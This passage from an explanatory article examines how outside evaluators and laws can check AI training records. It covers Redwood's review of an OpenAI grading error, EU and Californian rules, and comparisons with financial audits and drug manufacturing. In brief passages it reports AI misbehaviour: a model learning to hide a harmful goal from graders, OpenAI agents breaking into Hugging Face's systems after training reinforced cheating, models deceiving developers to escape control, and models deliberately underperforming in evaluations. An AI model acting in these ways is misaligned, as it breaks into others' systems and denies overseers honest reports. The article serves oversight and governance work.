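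Redwood's review illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The affected trajectories were 1.5% of the total, so this would involve 15 trajectories in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, apparently an arithmetic error.) The average scores would hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out the graders disagreeing in 1% of cases, because graders that could not see the reasoning might disagree with each other more often than that when their instructions differed slightly.

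Whether 15 in a million is enough to teach the model anything depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI withheld for commercial reasons. If the run used ten trillion tokens, as the review supposes it might have, 15 in a million would be about 150 million tokens. OpenAI ran separate experiments in which graders saw the reasoning. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties but thought that others, such as how often a model admits to a bad goal, might change faster.

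The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised about releasing the models. That judgment depends on trusting OpenAI, because the evidence looks very reasonable to someone who assumes that the undisclosed facts favour the company but would not convince someone who assumes that it chose what to report in order to reassure readers.

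The review still improved the public record. Redwood received an early draft that lacked answers to several crucial questions, and OpenAI added the answers after Redwood asked. An evaluator inside the company could ask the people who hold the records such questions and check their answers.

A company can also limit an outside review so that it excludes training entirely. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research reports that OpenAI later searched the reasoning from a training run that contributed to the model responsible. OpenAI found increasing rates of complex cheating and wrote that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour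 arose during training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, a provider must describe its training methods, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must also state where the data came from, how it selected and filtered the data, how much computing power it used and how long training took. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also give details of their evaluations and of changes to the model such as alignment training and fine-tuning.

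A provider can meet these requirements with a description of the process it intended to follow. If a company wrote that its rewards did not depend on the model's reasoning, a reader could not tell from the document alone that they did in 8% of episodes.

The EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, says more about keeping documents. Signatories keep earlier versions of the model documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. They also keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years, and track the key decisions in their assessment of systemic risks. The code's more detailed technical requirements mostly concern tests of the model. For example, Apollo Research points out that the code covers models that deliberately underperform in evaluations and requires providers to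 leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses a request or supplies misleading information up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to ask for reward code, transcripts or checkpoints, but a provider may already have deleted them without breaking any specific retention rule.

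California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. These can include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state another way to learn about events missing from a company's records.

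SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security. The company must explain the redaction as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years. This preserves the company's description of its practices, but SB 53 has no similar rule for the underlying data and logs.

Neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 requires a company to make training replayable, keep its checkpoints or publish hashes of its records during the run. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside review. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The auditors' conclusions about training will still depend on what the developer has kept.

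### Records in accounting and drug manufacturing

Other industries also rely on records to check processes that nobody can repeat. A financial auditor cannot rerun a company's year, so the auditor examines a sample of transactions and gives an opinion with reasonable, not absolute, assurance. Apollo cites financial auditors as evidence that outsiders can handle valuable secrets, since auditors routinely see information that could move share prices.

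Financial auditors can check a company's records against matching records held by other parties, which AI evaluators mostly cannot do. A sale in one company's books should appear as a purchase in another's, and an auditor can ask a bank directly how much money an account contains. A cloud provider's bills could help confirm how much computing an AI developer used, but no bank or customer holds a copy of the reward code or the training transcripts.

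Confirmation from outside the company also has to be genuine. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, although its auditor had approved the accounts for years. Fabricated training records might be harder to expose, because no money would be missing for a creditor to notice.

Drug manufacturing is a closer comparison. Under US regulations, the manufacturer follows a written master record and keeps a separate record for each batch. Staff document each significant step when they perform it, including who did the work and who supervised or checked it. The manufacturer compares the amount of product with the amount the ingredients should have yielded, and has to investigate any unexplained discrepancy. If the records are electronic, the system logs each change with a time and preserves the earlier entry.

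The manufacturer also keeps reserve samples of the drug, usually until a year after the batch expires. If someone later doubts the record, a laboratory can test a sample. Saved checkpoints could serve a similar purpose in AI, and they also preserve intermediate stages of training. Comparing the computing a developer bought with the computing in its logs would be similar to the check on yield, and could reveal unlogged runs.

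The comparison with drug manufacturing is weakest for the written process. Regulators approve a drug's manufacturing process before the drug goes on sale, and inspectors can compare each batch record with it. AI developers change data, code and environments throughout training, as Meta and ByteDance did in their production runs. Anthropic's confusion over Opus 4 suggests that staff may not agree on which practices count as deviations. A change log would therefore need to record the rule in force at each point as well as the changes.

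### Who chooses what the evaluator sees

Apollo suggests several ways to begin without exposing a developer's most valuable secrets. The evaluator and developer could choose two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave differently, and examine only the data used between them. They could also study an old run. Or the evaluator could write questions for an AI grader, and the developer could run the grader on its transcripts and return the scores. Each method makes access easier to negotiate but gives the developer some control over the evidence. For example, a developer running the grader could leave out the worst transcripts, making the scores look better than they should.

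A commitment made during training would make such omissions harder. The developer could publish a daily Merkle root of its transcripts, and the evaluator could later choose transcripts at random by number. A developer who wanted to falsify a transcript would then have to do so before knowing which ones the evaluator would request.

Secure hardware could prevent the developer from altering the grader's results. MINT Research describes a test in August 2026 in which an outside group, AVERI, evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a protected area of a chip. The setup hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The test still required some trust, because AVERI could not inspect all the code and Google's own services helped to verify the hardware. A similar arrangement could run an evaluator's search over confidential transcripts, but the search would cover only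 the transcripts that the company loaded.

Redaction also lets the company shape what the public learns. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". As a partial safeguard for its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic makes the redacted text available to an internal review team and says it will show it to some outside reviewers. It asks all of these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

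Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may also become reluctant to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that employees will become the evaluators' friends. But if evaluators work from documents at a distance, the company can more easily withhold something without anyone noticing. Rotating staff and publishing the terms of access could reduce the danger, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already covers publication.

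Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it intends to do such assessments itself. Evaluators, like financial auditors, may hesitate to offend the companies that pay them. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested paying for audits from a common industry fund, or letting companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.
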